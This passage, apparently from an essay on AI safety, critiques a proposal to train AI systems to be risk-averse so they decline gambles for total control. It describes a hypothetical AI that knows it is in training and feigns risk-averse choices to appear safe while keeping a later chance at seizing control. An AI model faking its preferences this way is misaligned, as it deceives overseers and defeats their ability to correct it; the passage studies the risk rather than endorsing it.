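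An AI's choices about small prizes can also be a poor guide to its choices about large ones. If the AI in Forethought's example were 10,000 times less risk-averse, it would be roughly indifferent between a certain $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,001, so its values would look almost linear. Yet it would still turn down a gamble for the universe in exchange for about $3.94 million.

The opposite mistake, taking a linear AI for a risk-averse one, is more dangerous. A linear AI that knew it was in training could choose a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 to appear safe. This would cost it $10 on average, far less than a later chance of total control would be worth to it. Forethought recognises this danger and hopes that training can make an AI risk-averse before it understands its situation well enough to pretend. GPT-4o learned to make risk-averse choices from only 32 examples, which is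 encouraging, but an AI that was pretending could learn to give the same answers just as quickly.
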